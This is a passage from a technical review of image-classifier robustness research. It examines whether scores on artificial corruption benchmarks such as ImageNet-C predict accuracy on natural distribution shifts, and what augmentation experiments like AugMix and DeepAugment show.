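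Even the better correlations depend on details of the filter. The table uses the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs. Taori and colleagues also wrote their own versions of most filters and fed the results straight to the models, without JPEG compression. With those versions, the correlation with ObjectNet falls from 0.48 to 0.11 for brightness and from 0.39 to −0.04 for defocus blur. The versions differ in their code as well as in compression, so we can't tell which explains the drop. Either way, correlations that change this much between versions of the same filter are a poor basis for prediction.

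A test that predicts how well models do on other images also need not be useful for training. A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with changed brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, hardly different from the −0.36 of a baseline ResNet-50. Training on these pictures doesn't seem to give a model whatever makes some models good at both tests.

### Small differences on ImageNetV2

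Effective robustness hardly varies on ImageNetV2, which limits how much we should conclude from the figure of 0.24. The values that Taori and colleagues list range from about −1.4 to +2.1 points, whereas on corruptions the same measure reaches 14 points for a ResNet-50 trained with two strong augmentation methods.

Some of this small variation is accidental. Four of the ResNet-50s that Taori and colleagues class as standard models have standard accuracies close to 76%, but their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges from −0.77 to +0.31 points. Since networks with the same architecture and training pictures can differ by a full point, many of the differences between treated models may also be due to chance. Random variation in either score lowers a correlation, even when the underlying relation is strong.

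The near-zero correlation on ObjectNet is better evidence against averaged corruptions, because models lose much more accuracy there and have more room to differ. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer similarly wanted ObjectNet as the main example, because a re-analysis had attributed most of the gap on ImageNetV2 to how its pictures were selected. After reading the reply to the reviews, the reviewer gave this objection less weight but still preferred ObjectNet.

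The same reviewer complained that the paper sometimes reads as if it covered all natural shifts. None of the seven test sets concentrates on night scenes or bad weather, for example. Even if accuracy on fog-filtered images doesn't predict accuracy on ObjectNet, it might still predict accuracy in real fog, which the filter's designers wanted to imitate.

### Categories of corruption

Laugros and colleagues started from the possibility that the usual corruptions are badly chosen. Their earlier paper, *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021), introduced a measure of how much robustness to one corruption carries over to another. If several corruptions in a test set overlap in this way, the average score gives too much weight to what they have in common.

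To calculate the score for corruptions a and b, one trains a network f_a on pictures with corruption a, a network f_b on pictures with corruption b, and a network f_0 on ordinary pictures. With R_a(f) for the robustness of f to corruption a, the overlapping score is

O(a, b) = max{ 0, ½ · [ (R_b(f_a) − R_b(f_0)) / (R_b(f_b) − R_b(f_0)) + (R_a(f_b) − R_a(f_0)) / (R_a(f_a) − R_a(f_0)) ] }.

The first fraction is how much training on a improves the score on b, divided by how much training on b improves it. The second is the same with a and b exchanged. Suppose the ordinary network scores 40 on both corruptions and each specialised network scores 70 on the corruption it was trained on. If the network trained on a scores 55 on b, and the one trained on b scores 49 on a, the fractions are 15/30 and 9/30, and the overlapping score is 0.4. The overlapping score is 0 when training on either corruption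 doesn't improve the score on the other.

Laugros and colleagues used this measure to sort 40 corruptions into six categories. Models' scores on two corruptions from the same category had a mean correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for corruptions from different categories. A fourth kind of blur therefore adds much less new information to a test set than a corruption from a category it lacks.

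A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose k corruption scores vary equally, each correlates at r with the score on a natural test set, and each pair correlates at c. Their average then correlates with the natural score at

r · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)c) ).

A selection of corruptions can predict fairly well even when each one is a weak predictor. For example, six corruptions might each have r = 0.37. If they come from six different categories, with c = 0.10, the square root is 2 and their average reaches 0.74. If all six come from one category, with c = 0.67, the average reaches only 0.43.

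Laugros and colleagues correlated models' scores on different selections of corruptions with the same models' scores on five natural test sets, including ImageNetV2. Balanced selections that covered all six categories of corruption had a mean correlation of 0.748. This was higher than for two established benchmarks, ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, which measures how steady predictions are as a picture changes slightly. The better of the two benchmarks averaged 0.702.

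Balancing has only a small advantage, and the comparison uses 21 models. A single correlation of 0.70 measured on 21 independent models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.39 to 0.87. Testing every selection on the same models makes the comparison more precise than this interval suggests, but the selections could still rank differently on another 21 models. More strikingly, even the established benchmarks seem to predict well, whereas Taori and colleagues found that averaged corruptions barely predict at all on ImageNetV2.

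### Standard accuracy as a common cause

Laugros and colleagues measured robustness to both corrupted and natural pictures by the drop in accuracy. This drop is independent of standard accuracy only if accuracy on the shifted pictures rises point for point with standard accuracy, which it doesn't on these test sets. In Taori and colleagues' figures, VGG-16, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and EfficientNet-B5 have standard accuracies of 72%, 76%, 78% and 83%, and their drops on averaged corruptions are 40, 35, 31 and 23 points. The drop on ImageNetV2 also tends to shrink as standard accuracy rises, to an expected 8.6 points for an ordinary model with a standard accuracy of 88%. A set of models that differ in standard accuracy can therefore show correlated drops even if corruption robustness is unrelated to natural robustness.

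The models in this table are invented to isolate the effect. To keep the arithmetic simple, the baselines are straight lines in percentage points. A model with standard accuracy x should reach 1.5x − 75 on corrupted pictures and 1.4x − 40 on natural ones. These lines are also the best fit to the four models.

| | Model E | Model F | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
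| Accuracy on corrupted pictures | 17% | 28% | 43% | 62% |
| Accuracy on natural shift | 43% | 61% | 69% | 87% |
| Drop on corrupted pictures | 43 | 42 | 37 | 28 |
| Drop on natural shift | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Effective robustness, corrupted | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Effective robustness, natural | −1 | +3 | −3 | +1 |

The two shifted accuracies correlate at 0.98 and the two drops at 0.84, but effective robustness on one test has a correlation of exactly 0 with effective robustness on the other. The correlation between the drops is therefore misleading as evidence that the corruption test works. The corruption test ranks the four models correctly by natural accuracy, but it adds nothing to standard accuracy, which also ranks them correctly and correlates with natural accuracy at 0.99.

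Something similar seems to have happened with real models. In an earlier study, Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between robustness across video frames and accuracy under changes of brightness, hue and saturation. After allowing for standard accuracy, Taori and colleagues found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.5 for colour corruptions. They used videos that had been cleaned more thoroughly, which may explain part of the difference. They also examined a network trained on pictures with altered saturation. It lost 1 point when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for a baseline network, but it lost 18 points across video frames, compared with 19 for the baseline.

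Differences in standard accuracy may also explain some of Laugros and colleagues' result, but how much is uncertain. It depends on how widely their 21 models vary in standard accuracy. The correlation of 0.10 between categories suggests that other factors also matter, because if standard accuracy drove all the scores, as in the invented example, corruptions from different categories would correlate strongly too. Recalculating the correlations for the same models with effective robustness would separate the effect of standard accuracy from that of other factors.

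A buyer who has only the corruption scores of several finished models, and not their standard accuracies, can reasonably use the raw correlation to choose between them. A researcher who wants to know whether a treatment for blur and noise will also help on new photographs needs effective robustness, because the treated and untreated networks usually have about the same standard accuracy. People have mostly used corruption tests for this second purpose, where the evidence from correlations is much weaker.

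### When shifted accuracy follows standard accuracy

This argument relies on the close relation between standard and shifted accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how general that relation is, using more than 3,000 trained models, from simple methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They plotted both accuracies on the probit scale, which stretches the values near 0% and 100% much as the logit scale does, and fitted a straight line.

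| Training pictures | Shifted test set | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of the test set | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog filter | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness filter | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Satellite pictures, 2016–2018 | 0.984 |

When Miller and colleagues changed a network's size, trained it for longer or trained it on fewer of the same pictures, its results moved along the line but not off it.

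They offer a simple mathematical model that produces such lines. Suppose there are two classes, and a picture is a list of d numbers. The pictures of one class scatter evenly in all directions around a centre μ, and those of the other around −μ, with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier multiplies the numbers by weights θ, adds them up and chooses a class by the sign of the sum. Its accuracy is

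acc = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the shifted data, the centre moves to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. The accuracy is now

acc′ = Φ( (α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖) ).

In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any θ that was fixed without knowledge of it, so the term with Δ is close to zero. Leaving it out gives

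Φ⁻¹(acc′) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc),

which is a straight line on the probit scale. The weights θ have dropped out, so all linear classifiers fall on the same line, good or bad. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 84% standard accuracy reaches 76% under the shift, and one with 97.7% reaches 91.9%.

The model also explains why Gaussian noise can move classifiers off the line. In real photographs, pixel values don't vary independently, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If their covariance is Σ, the denominator in the first formula becomes √(θᵀΣθ). Adding independent noise of standard deviation s to each pixel changes this to √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²). Of two classifiers with the same standard accuracy, one may rely on fine details that vary little in ordinary photographs. It needs large weights to use them, so ‖θ‖² is large and the noise reduces its accuracy more.

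Noise whose covariance is proportional to that of the pictures should not have this effect, since it enlarges the denominator by the same factor for every classifier. Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. R² was 0.44 with independent noise and 0.93 with noise that matched the pictures' covariance. This result supports the explanation well, although they concede that it doesn't explain why fog gives such a tight line. They also found that every corruption followed a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 version, and they leave the reason as an open question.

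Natural shifts can also break the linear relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. In Camelyon17, networks detect tumours in tissue samples, and the test samples come from a hospital absent from the training data. Staining and imaging differ between hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Strong augmentation in training reduced this spread but did not remove it. Standard accuracy therefore helps little in choosing a model here, and a deformation test can add much more than it does for ImageNetV2. A filter that changes the colour of the stain would be an obvious candidate.

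Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that standard and shifted accuracy can even correlate negatively when the training data is noisy and the inputs contain nuisance features, which carry no real information about the class. They prove a lower bound on the shifted error of a linear classifier under such conditions. When the correlation is negative, a developer who picks the model with the highest standard accuracy would tend to pick a worse one for the shifted data.

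In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) looked for the pattern across a much wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and used 172 pairs of ordinary and shifted data sets. Accuracy on ordinary and shifted data tended to rise together, but the form of this relationship depended heavily on the data set. The near-perfect line for ImageNetV2 is therefore a poor guide to how the two accuracies will relate for X-rays or images of factory parts.

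### The choice of models

A correlation across models depends on which models are included. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNet-R correlates with corruption robustness at 0.35 overall, but at 0.76 among models that used neither adversarial training nor extra data. Which figure applies depends on the kind of model a developer is considering.

A large number of models can also make a correlation look more precise than it is. About 116 of the models in Taori and colleagues' collection had a robustness treatment or extra training data. If they were independent, the correlation of 0.24 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.40. But many are closely related, such as a series of EfficientNets that differ in size, or three versions of the same network with slightly different smoothing filters. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and families with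 many models have more influence on the result.

Effective robustness can also distort a correlation because, as Miller and colleagues point out, a model can rise above the baseline by guessing. On the steep baseline from the example of models A and B, an ordinary model with 90% standard accuracy reaches 84.5% under shift. If that model ignores the picture half the time and chooses one of 1,000 classes at random, its accuracies fall to about 45% and 42%. The baseline predicts only 33% under shift for a model with 45% standard accuracy, so the half-random model has an effective robustness of about 9 points. Some treated models in these collections have low standard accuracy, and part of their apparent robustness could be of this kind. Taori and colleagues' relative robustness reveals the problem, because the model's accuracy under shift has halved.

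Differences in training data cause the greatest difficulty for the baseline. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures without training them on CIFAR-10. The results formed a separate line, on which accuracy on the reproduced test set was closer to accuracy on the original. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had an advantage on the original test set that they partly lost on the reproduction, whereas the ImageNet networks never had it. On photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras, networks first trained on ImageNet followed a different line even after further training on the task, but on satellite pictures they followed the same line as other networks.

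ImageNet accuracy is thus not a comparable baseline for every model. A network trained on ImageNet is tested there on images like those it learned from, whereas CLIP learned from web pictures and captions. If CLIP loses less accuracy than the baseline predicts, it may handle unfamiliar pictures better, or it may simply have lacked the other network's advantage on ImageNet. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi et al., 2023) addresses this by predicting accuracy on shifted data from several standard test sets at once, chosen to cover the training data of all the models compared. With this baseline, much of the apparent robustness advantage of CLIP-like models disappeared.

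The models in the two main comparisons date from 2021 or earlier, and most of those in Taori and colleagues' collection were trained only on ImageNet. The correlations of 0.24 and 0.748 are therefore not reliable estimates of how well corruption scores predict performance elsewhere for current models trained on web images. Both would have to be measured again, with a baseline that accounts for differences in the models' training data.

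## Training experiments on whether gains on deformed images carry over

A training experiment changes only how a network is trained, whereas correlations compare finished models that differ in architecture, size and training all at once. Researchers train one copy of a network in the ordinary way and another on artificially altered pictures, and check that the second copy does better on a deformation test. Then they test both copies on unaltered pictures from outside the ordinary test set. If the second copy does better there too, and its ordinary accuracy has hardly changed, the new training probably caused the gain.

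Such a result shows that the training method helps with a real shift. It is weaker evidence for the deformation test, which is useful only if its score distinguishes methods that help from those that don't. Researchers have to compare several methods to check this.

### AugMix and DeepAugment

Hendrycks and colleagues did this with two kinds of augmentation, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix, the simpler one, takes a training picture and applies randomly chosen operations, such as shifting it sideways or reducing the number of colour levels. It may apply several operations in a row, or apply them to separate copies and blend the results. The original version of AugMix also trains the network to give similar answers for differently altered copies of the same picture.

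Hendrycks and colleagues introduced DeepAugment, which distorts training pictures by passing them through damaged neural networks. It uses two networks, one built to compress pictures and one built to increase their resolution, whose output normally looks much like the input. The team damaged the networks, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs, and also disturbed the signals passing between layers. The output still shows the same object, but distorted. The damage changes every so often, so different pictures are distorted in different ways. Running all of ImageNet through both networks gives two distorted copies of the training set, and the classifier trains on these together with the originals.

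The distortions don't resemble anything that happens to real photographs, and producing them doesn't require a trained network. When the team replaced the two networks with small ones that had random weights, the error on ImageNet-R was 57.6%, close to the original method's 57.8%. This suggests that variety matters more than realism, at least on this test.

Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment includes any of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions. The table gives results for a ResNet-50. The first two columns of numbers cover the same 200 classes.

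| Training | Error on ordinary pictures | Error on ImageNet-R | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9% | 63.9% | 76.7 |
| Speckle noise | 8.1% | 62.1% | 68.3 |
| Style transfer | 8.9% | 58.5% | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 7.1% | 58.9% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 7.5% | 57.8% | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0% | 53.2% | 53.6 |
| Pretraining on ten times as many labelled pictures | 7.0% | 62.8% | 65.8 |

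Combining DeepAugment and AugMix lowered the mean corruption error by 23 points and the error on ImageNet-R by almost 11 points. Error on ordinary images stayed about the same, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain on ImageNet-R's renditions. The combination also cut the ImageNet-R error of ResNeXt-101, a network more than three times as large, from 57.5% to 47.9%.

In the other rows, the corruption score is a poorer guide to error on ImageNet-R. AugMix and the extra pretraining led to nearly the same mean corruption error and nearly the same ordinary error, but AugMix lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 5 points and the pretraining by only 1. Speckle noise gave a slightly better corruption score than style transfer, but style transfer lowered the error on ImageNet-R by three times as much. So a gain on corrupted images can carry over to ImageNet-R, but how much carries over depends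 on the training method.

### Storefronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested shifts that have little to do with artistic style. For StreetView StoreFronts, they cut pictures of shops and other businesses out of Google Street View, in 20 classes such as bakery, bank and pharmacy. The 200,000 training pictures come from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and a newer type of camera took them in 2019. Each shifted test set changes only the year, the camera or the country. These are the error rates:

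| Training | No shift | Older camera | Year 2017 | France | Increase from no shift to France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2% | 28.6% | 27.7% | 56.7% | 29.5 points |
| Speckle noise | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.2% | 57.4% | 28.9 points |
| Style transfer | 29.9% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 59.3% | 29.4 points |
| DeepAugment | 30.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 59.1% | 28.6 points |
| AugMix | 26.6% | 28.0% | 26.5% | 55.4% | 28.8 points |

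Error roughly doubled on the pictures from France, whichever training method was used. Style transfer and DeepAugment, the single methods that helped most on renditions, raised error on the French pictures by more than 2 points. AugMix lowered it by 1.3 points, but it also lowered error on pictures without a shift, and the gap between the two stayed close to 29 points. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report results for DeepAugment and AugMix combined on the French pictures.

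The older camera and the earlier year barely raise the standard network's error, so augmentation has almost no added error to remove. The team found no conspicuous difference between those pictures and the training pictures. French buildings and shopfronts look noticeably different, and many of the signs are presumably in French, so distorting pictures of American pharmacies doesn't teach a network what French ones look like.

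DeepFashion Remixed tests networks on changes in how people photograph clothing. The team trained networks on 48,000 pictures with a fixed combination of garment size, viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, then tested them on eight sets that each changed one of these factors. Since a picture can contain several garments, the score is mean average precision, which rises as a network gets better at ranking pictures that contain a given type of garment above those that don't.

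The standard ResNet-50 scored 77.6 on unshifted pictures and 55.1 on average over the eight shifts. AugMix raised these scores by 2.8 and 2.2 points, style transfer by 2.6 and 2.0, and DeepAugment by 2.1 and 1.2. The gains on shifted pictures were no larger than one would expect from the gains on unshifted pictures.

One comparison in this data set helps show whether a deformation has to resemble the real condition. Random erasing imitates partly hidden objects by deleting rectangles from training pictures. It raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, while style transfer, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2. The difference is small and could be chance, but imitating hidden objects brought no special benefit.

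Gains on ImageNet-A were also small. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 3.9%, while extra pretraining, which hardly helped on renditions, raised it to 11.4%. A ResNet-50 is a poor choice for this test because ImageNet-A consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong. But the combination also helped ResNeXt-101 only slightly, raising its accuracy from 10.2% to 11.5%.

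### The dispute over ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the result on ImageNet-R refutes Taori and colleagues. They describe the gains on renditions and on a small set of real blurry photographs as a "resounding validation" of synthetic tests. They were responding to an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper, from 2019, which covered only ImageNetV2 and a set of video frames.

In the published version, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their analysis. They found that DeepAugment with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, which they call substantial, but they found none from DeepAugment on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. They kept their conclusion that existing methods bring "little to no consistent improvements on real data".

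The two teams thus agree on the measurements. The ImageNet-R results refute the claim that training on artificial changes can never help with unaltered pictures, but the storefront and clothing results support the weaker claim that such help is inconsistent. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves conclude that no method they tested helped with every shift, and that the methods that help with texture and local image statistics do not help with geographic changes. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the phrase "resounding validation", unless the phrase applies only to shifts in a picture's surface appearance.

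Most of the evidence is consistent with the benefit being limited to texture. Augmentation helped on renditions and blurry photographs, which differ from ordinary photographs in texture and fine detail. It helped little on foreign shopfronts, hidden garments, or the new photographs in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. Style transfer, which changes texture most directly, was also among the more effective methods on ImageNet-R.

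Taori and colleagues report another case of transfer on YTBB-Robust, a test set of frames from online videos. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed pictures was 6.3 points more accurate on single frames than an ordinary ResNet-50, and its effective robustness was 5.4 points. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points and gave an effective robustness of 3.6 points. The same methods did not help consistently on other natural test sets, and the team does not settle why. Online videos are usually compressed, so these networks may have been trained on something close to the real damage. If so, this is a second case in which training on an artificial change to the surface of a picture helped with a real one.

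Hendrycks and colleagues mention another possible explanation besides texture. DeepAugment and AugMix may fail on French shopfronts only because they never change the design of a building, and an augmentation that did might help. In that case, the particular augmentations people have used limit the benefit, and a wider range could extend it to other shifts.

Adversarial training has produced mixed results, so "training on artificial changes" is too broad a category for a general conclusion. Taori and colleagues found that, among networks trained without extra data, the one with the highest effective robustness on ImageNet-R (22.7 points) combined adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise from its internal signals. Its accuracy there was also 5.7 points higher than that of its counterpart without these changes. But when Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained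 ResNet-50, its error on ImageNet-R was 68.6%, compared with 63.9% for the standard network, and its mean corruption error rose to 94.0.

### Similarity between training and test

A network can also raise its score on a deformation test by training on similar deformations. Researchers usually try to prevent this by leaving the test corruptions out of training, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this may not be enough.

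In their first experiment, the team trained each network on CIFAR-10 with one type of simple operation, then tested it on motion blur, which was not one of those operations. Networks trained on geometric operations did much better than a network trained without any of the operations, while those trained on colour changes did no better. Following AugMix, the team had overlaid several altered copies of each training picture. When the copies are shifted by different amounts, the overlay looks like a blurred photograph, so the networks trained on geometric operations had in effect already trained on blur.

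To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues first describe what an alteration does to pictures in general. They take a network trained without special augmentation and record the output h of its last hidden layer, a list of numbers that summarises the picture. For an alteration t, they compute the average change in this list over a sample of pictures x:

f(t) = E_x[ h(t(x)) − h(x) ].

Two alterations are similar if their values of f are close together, even if the programs behind them have nothing in common. An augmentation method produces many different alterations, so the team draws a large sample A from it, 100,000 in their main experiment. The distance from the method to a corruption C is the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest alteration in the sample:

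d(A, C) = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − E_{c∈C}[ f(c) ] ‖.

They call this the minimal sample distance. Suppose f had only two numbers, and a corruption's average effect was at (4, 0). An augmentation method with three alterations at (0, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 1) would have a minimal sample distance of 1, the distance from the third alteration to the corruption. The centre of the three alterations is about 3.1 away from the corruption, so comparing averages would make the method look much less relevant.

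The team chose the nearest alteration because a network needs only a few relevant examples. They trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until the share of training pictures with impulse noise was almost zero. A broad augmentation method can therefore prepare a network for a corruption even if only a small fraction of the method's alterations resemble it.

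Mintun and colleagues then trained networks with all 512 possible subsets of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks whose training images were closer to a corruption usually made fewer errors on it. Brightness was a clear exception.

Part of this correlation could reflect variety alone, because a larger selection of operations is more likely to include one close to any given corruption and may also improve training for other reasons. But the effects were specific to the corruption. Adding sideways shifts brought the training images closer to motion blur and lowered the error there, while solarising, which puts bright pixels into a picture, did the same for impulse noise. Neither operation brought the training images much closer to the other corruption. The team also found that adding a few alterations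 similar to a corruption lowered the error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it.

### Results on dissimilar corruptions

If similarity explains the gains on ImageNet-C, the gains should shrink on corruptions less like those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar (written with a bar over the C) to test this. They programmed 30 new corruptions, including warps, noise, colour distortions and patterns that cover parts of the picture. They selected the ten furthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance measure, and set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would make about as many errors on both tests. They fixed this procedure before looking at any of the augmentation methods' results.

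The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50s without dividing them by AlexNet's. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of an image, and AutoAugment applies combinations of simple operations that a search program selected to improve accuracy on ordinary images.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
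| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylised pictures | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Every gain shrinks on the new corruptions, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian and AugMix are practically tied on ImageNet-C, yet AugMix keeps more than half of its gain on the new corruptions, while Patch Gaussian keeps an eighth. The two DeepAugment rows are slightly less comparable with the rest because the team used networks that other researchers had already trained with different settings.

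Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation, including a vision transformer and Noisy Student, showed no consistent increase in error from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-C-bar, which suggests that ImageNet-C-bar isn't simply harder. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) therefore describes the problem as overfitting to particular types of corruption.

The new test is also a small sample, with only ten corruptions. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error on one type of regular wave pattern by 31 points, but on a pattern called inverse sparkles by little more than 2. Without two of the ten corruptions, the test would have shown AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian to be no better than standard training. Mintun and colleagues compare this to an ordinary learning problem in which the corruptions are the data. ImageNet-C contains 15 examples, and many augmentation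 methods contain about ten. They argue that with so few examples, researchers need a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for tuning are too similar to the 15 for this.

These results are evidence against treating a high ImageNet-C score as a sign that a network tolerates unfamiliar input in general. But the best methods kept more than half of their gains, so the networks had learned something that applied beyond one test.

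Mintun and colleagues suggest why Hendrycks and Taori disagree, though they did not test any real shifts. Gains may carry over when the artificial and real changes affect pictures in similar ways, and the two teams studied different real changes. This fits the results on renditions and shopfronts, but it remains a hypothesis. It is hard to check with Mintun's measure because the measure compares each altered picture with its original, and a collected painting has no matching photograph.

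### Augmentation on other kinds of data

Most of these experiments use ImageNet. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models to compare 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test data from eight data sets. They created 165 of the pairs by choosing which existing pictures to train on, and they used no deformed test pictures. With a set of simple coloured shapes, for instance, they could leave all blue shapes out of the training data, or select training pictures so that nearly every square was red, and then test on every combination of shape and colour.

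The other three pairs contain real shifts: animals photographed by automatic cameras at new locations, satellite pictures from new times and regions, and tissue samples from a different hospital. The study therefore can't show whether a deformation score predicts anything, but it can show whether training on altered pictures helps with these shifts. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the three pairs. The pretrained networks were first trained on ImageNet. RandAugment applies simple operations, chosen at random, to the training pictures.

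| Training | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| No special augmentation | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| AugMix | 52.0% | 68.1% |
| RandAugment | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 52.2% | 70.3% |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation gives the best overall results on both artificial and real data. For real shifts, this holds only with pretraining. Without pretraining, all three methods did slightly worse than plain training, though the differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty. With it, they gained 6 to 9 points. But larger pretrained networks did about as well without special augmentation, with a ResNet-50 reaching 67.8% and a vision transformer 70.9%.

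They also found that a method that helps with one shift tends to help with others, which seems to contradict the results on shopfronts. This may be partly because they compare accuracy under shift without subtracting what ordinary accuracy predicts. In their controlled experiments, augmentation improved a ResNet-18 even when there was no shift. A method that makes a network better in general will look helpful on many shifts, as AugMix did on clothing.

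### Stylised synthetic training pictures

More recent work still relies on artificial tests. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (December 2025) added pictures from a diffusion model to the original training photographs and repainted some of each in the style of random paintings. They also used TrivialAugment, another method that applies random simple operations. They reasoned that generated pictures have good shapes but slightly wrong textures, so replacing the textures should do no harm.

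Repainting made the generated pictures much less like the originals, as measured by FID score, but training on the repainted pictures worked better. The results below are accuracies on TinyImageNet, a smaller, low-resolution version of ImageNet, and on its two corrupted versions.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Corruptions from ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
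| With generated pictures | 73.4% | 33.4% | 39.9% |
| With generated pictures, stylisation and TrivialAugment | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

Compared with standard training, the full method gained 25 points on the usual corruptions and 14 on the dissimilar ones. But ordinary accuracy also rose by 11 points, almost entirely because of the generated pictures. The lower two rows separate the effects better because their ordinary accuracy is practically the same. Stylisation and TrivialAugment together added 16 points on the usual corruptions and only 5 on the dissimilar ones. As in Mintun and colleagues' experiments, much of the gain was specific to the usual corruptions.

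Siedel and colleagues also chose how much to stylise partly by measuring robustness on corrupted validation pictures, and they report the best of three training runs. Both choices probably make the published scores somewhat optimistic. They tested no natural shifts. A network trained this way might do better on renditions, as networks trained on stylised photographs did, but the gains on TinyImageNet's corrupted pictures are no evidence that it would handle photographs from a new camera or a foreign street.

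## Direct comparisons of artificial deformations with their real counterparts

The most direct way to check a blur filter against real blur is to test the same models on filtered photographs and on photographs that were blurred when taken. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet don't isolate blur.

The two sets of scores can agree in ranking without agreeing in size. Suppose a filter puts ten models in the same order as real blur does, but a training method that removes 20 points of error on filtered pictures removes only 7 on real ones. The filter would then be a good guide to which model to choose and a poor guide to how much better that model will be. A straight line fitted to the models' scores separates these properties:

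b = m · a + c.

Here a is a model's error on the artificial version and b is its error on the real one. The slope m measures how much of a difference in a carries over to b. The correlation r does not measure this, since it can be high with any positive slope.

Such a comparison needs several models, whereas the CNS-Bench team's comparison of generated with real weather used only one.

### Real and artificial blur

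Hendrycks and colleagues made Real Blurry Images, a test set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". The table compares errors on these photographs with the average error on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. Every model is a ResNet-50, and the gains are relative to standard training.

| Training or change | Artificial blur, error | Real blur, error | Gain, artificial | Gain, real |
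|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 65% | 58.7% | | |
| Speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| Self-attention layers | 62% | 56.5% | 3 points | 2.2 points |
| Style transfer | 61% | 56.7% | 4 points | 2.0 points |
| Pretraining on ten times as many labelled pictures | 59% | 54.8% | 6 points | 3.9 points |
| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| AugMix | 54% | 54.4% | 11 points | 4.3 points |
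| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% | 20 points | 7.0 points |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% | −9 points | −12.9 points |

The table here omits ResNet-152, a larger network that the paper also lists. Its entries for the four blurs aren't plain error rates, since they match the corruption errors in another table, which are normalised by AlexNet's errors.

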